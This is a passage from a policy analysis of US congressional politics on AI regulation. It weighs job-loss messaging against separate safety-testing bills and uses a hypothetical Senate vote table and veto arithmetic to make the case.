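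The government and its critics could therefore support the same Canadian-owned computing infrastructure, the government for growth and its critics for public control. That alliance would speed up AI adoption. The two sides would have to bargain separately over protection for workers, which they already disagree about.

### Should campaigners lead with jobs or keep safety separate?

Campaigners for AI rules have to decide whether to make jobs their main message. Most people expect job losses, unions have members and organisers across the country, and Hawley, a Republican, supports the message. A campaign about layoffs could reach many people who have never thought about testing AI models.

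Coalitions built on fear of job loss are difficult to hold because the remedies tend to come from one party. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that every named sponsor of Ron Wyden's bill to extend unemployment benefits is a Democrat. Elizabeth Warren and Casar, also Democrats, proposed the tax on AI use to fund jobs programmes. Republican voters may share the worry about jobs but still reject the tax. The industry can also respond to a campaign about jobs by offering retraining, which many campaigners already support, while the rules on AI stay unchanged.

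Campaigners could instead keep safety rules in a separate bill, so that members wouldn't have to agree about taxes, welfare or whether AI will cause mass unemployment. Safety rules also start with public support. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), another AI Policy Institute (AIPI) survey, 81% of likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation. However, guardrails were easy to choose because the question didn't include their cost or specify which ones people would get.

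The contents of a bill matter more than how widespread concern is. Suppose the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, has 52 Democrats and 48 Republicans.

| Bill | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of advanced AI | 52 | 12 | 64 |
| Testing and a robot tax | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| Testing and a ban on state AI laws | 35 | 22 | 57 |

Only the testing bill would pass. Adding a robot tax would lose too many Republicans for the bill to pass, even if the tax were popular with the public. Adding limits on state laws would win some Republicans but lose more Democrats. With different numbers, the bill limiting state laws could pass, and Trump would have more reason to sign it because he wants to override state laws.

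A separate safety bill has weaknesses too. Unions may not spend money on a bill that does nothing about layoffs, and voters who worry about work may not notice it. Interest could also fade. Solender observes that cooperation between the parties usually revives during crises, and the September bills followed public warnings from employees of AI companies. A rule that lets the government block a model would also be the kind of strong tool that divided state legislators.

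Campaigners can use different messages for different audiences. Hawley, for example, worked with one Democrat on a bill about layoffs and with another on a bill about dangerous AI. Separate bills let a senator support testing while opposing a robot tax, and let a union support layoff reports without taking a position on superintelligence. Evidence from the states and Congress favours separate bills over a single package, although neither of Hawley's has become law.

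The new Congress will test whether a bipartisan coalition for AI rules can hold from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that two Democrats, including Whitesides, and the Republican Moran are forming a House group on AI safety and innovation. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican, doubts that Congress will defy an industry that helps fund its members' campaigns.

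Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes. He has accepted voluntary federal reviews of new models, but if he vetoed mandatory ones, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. In the hypothetical Senate, the 64 votes for testing would be three short of the 67 needed.
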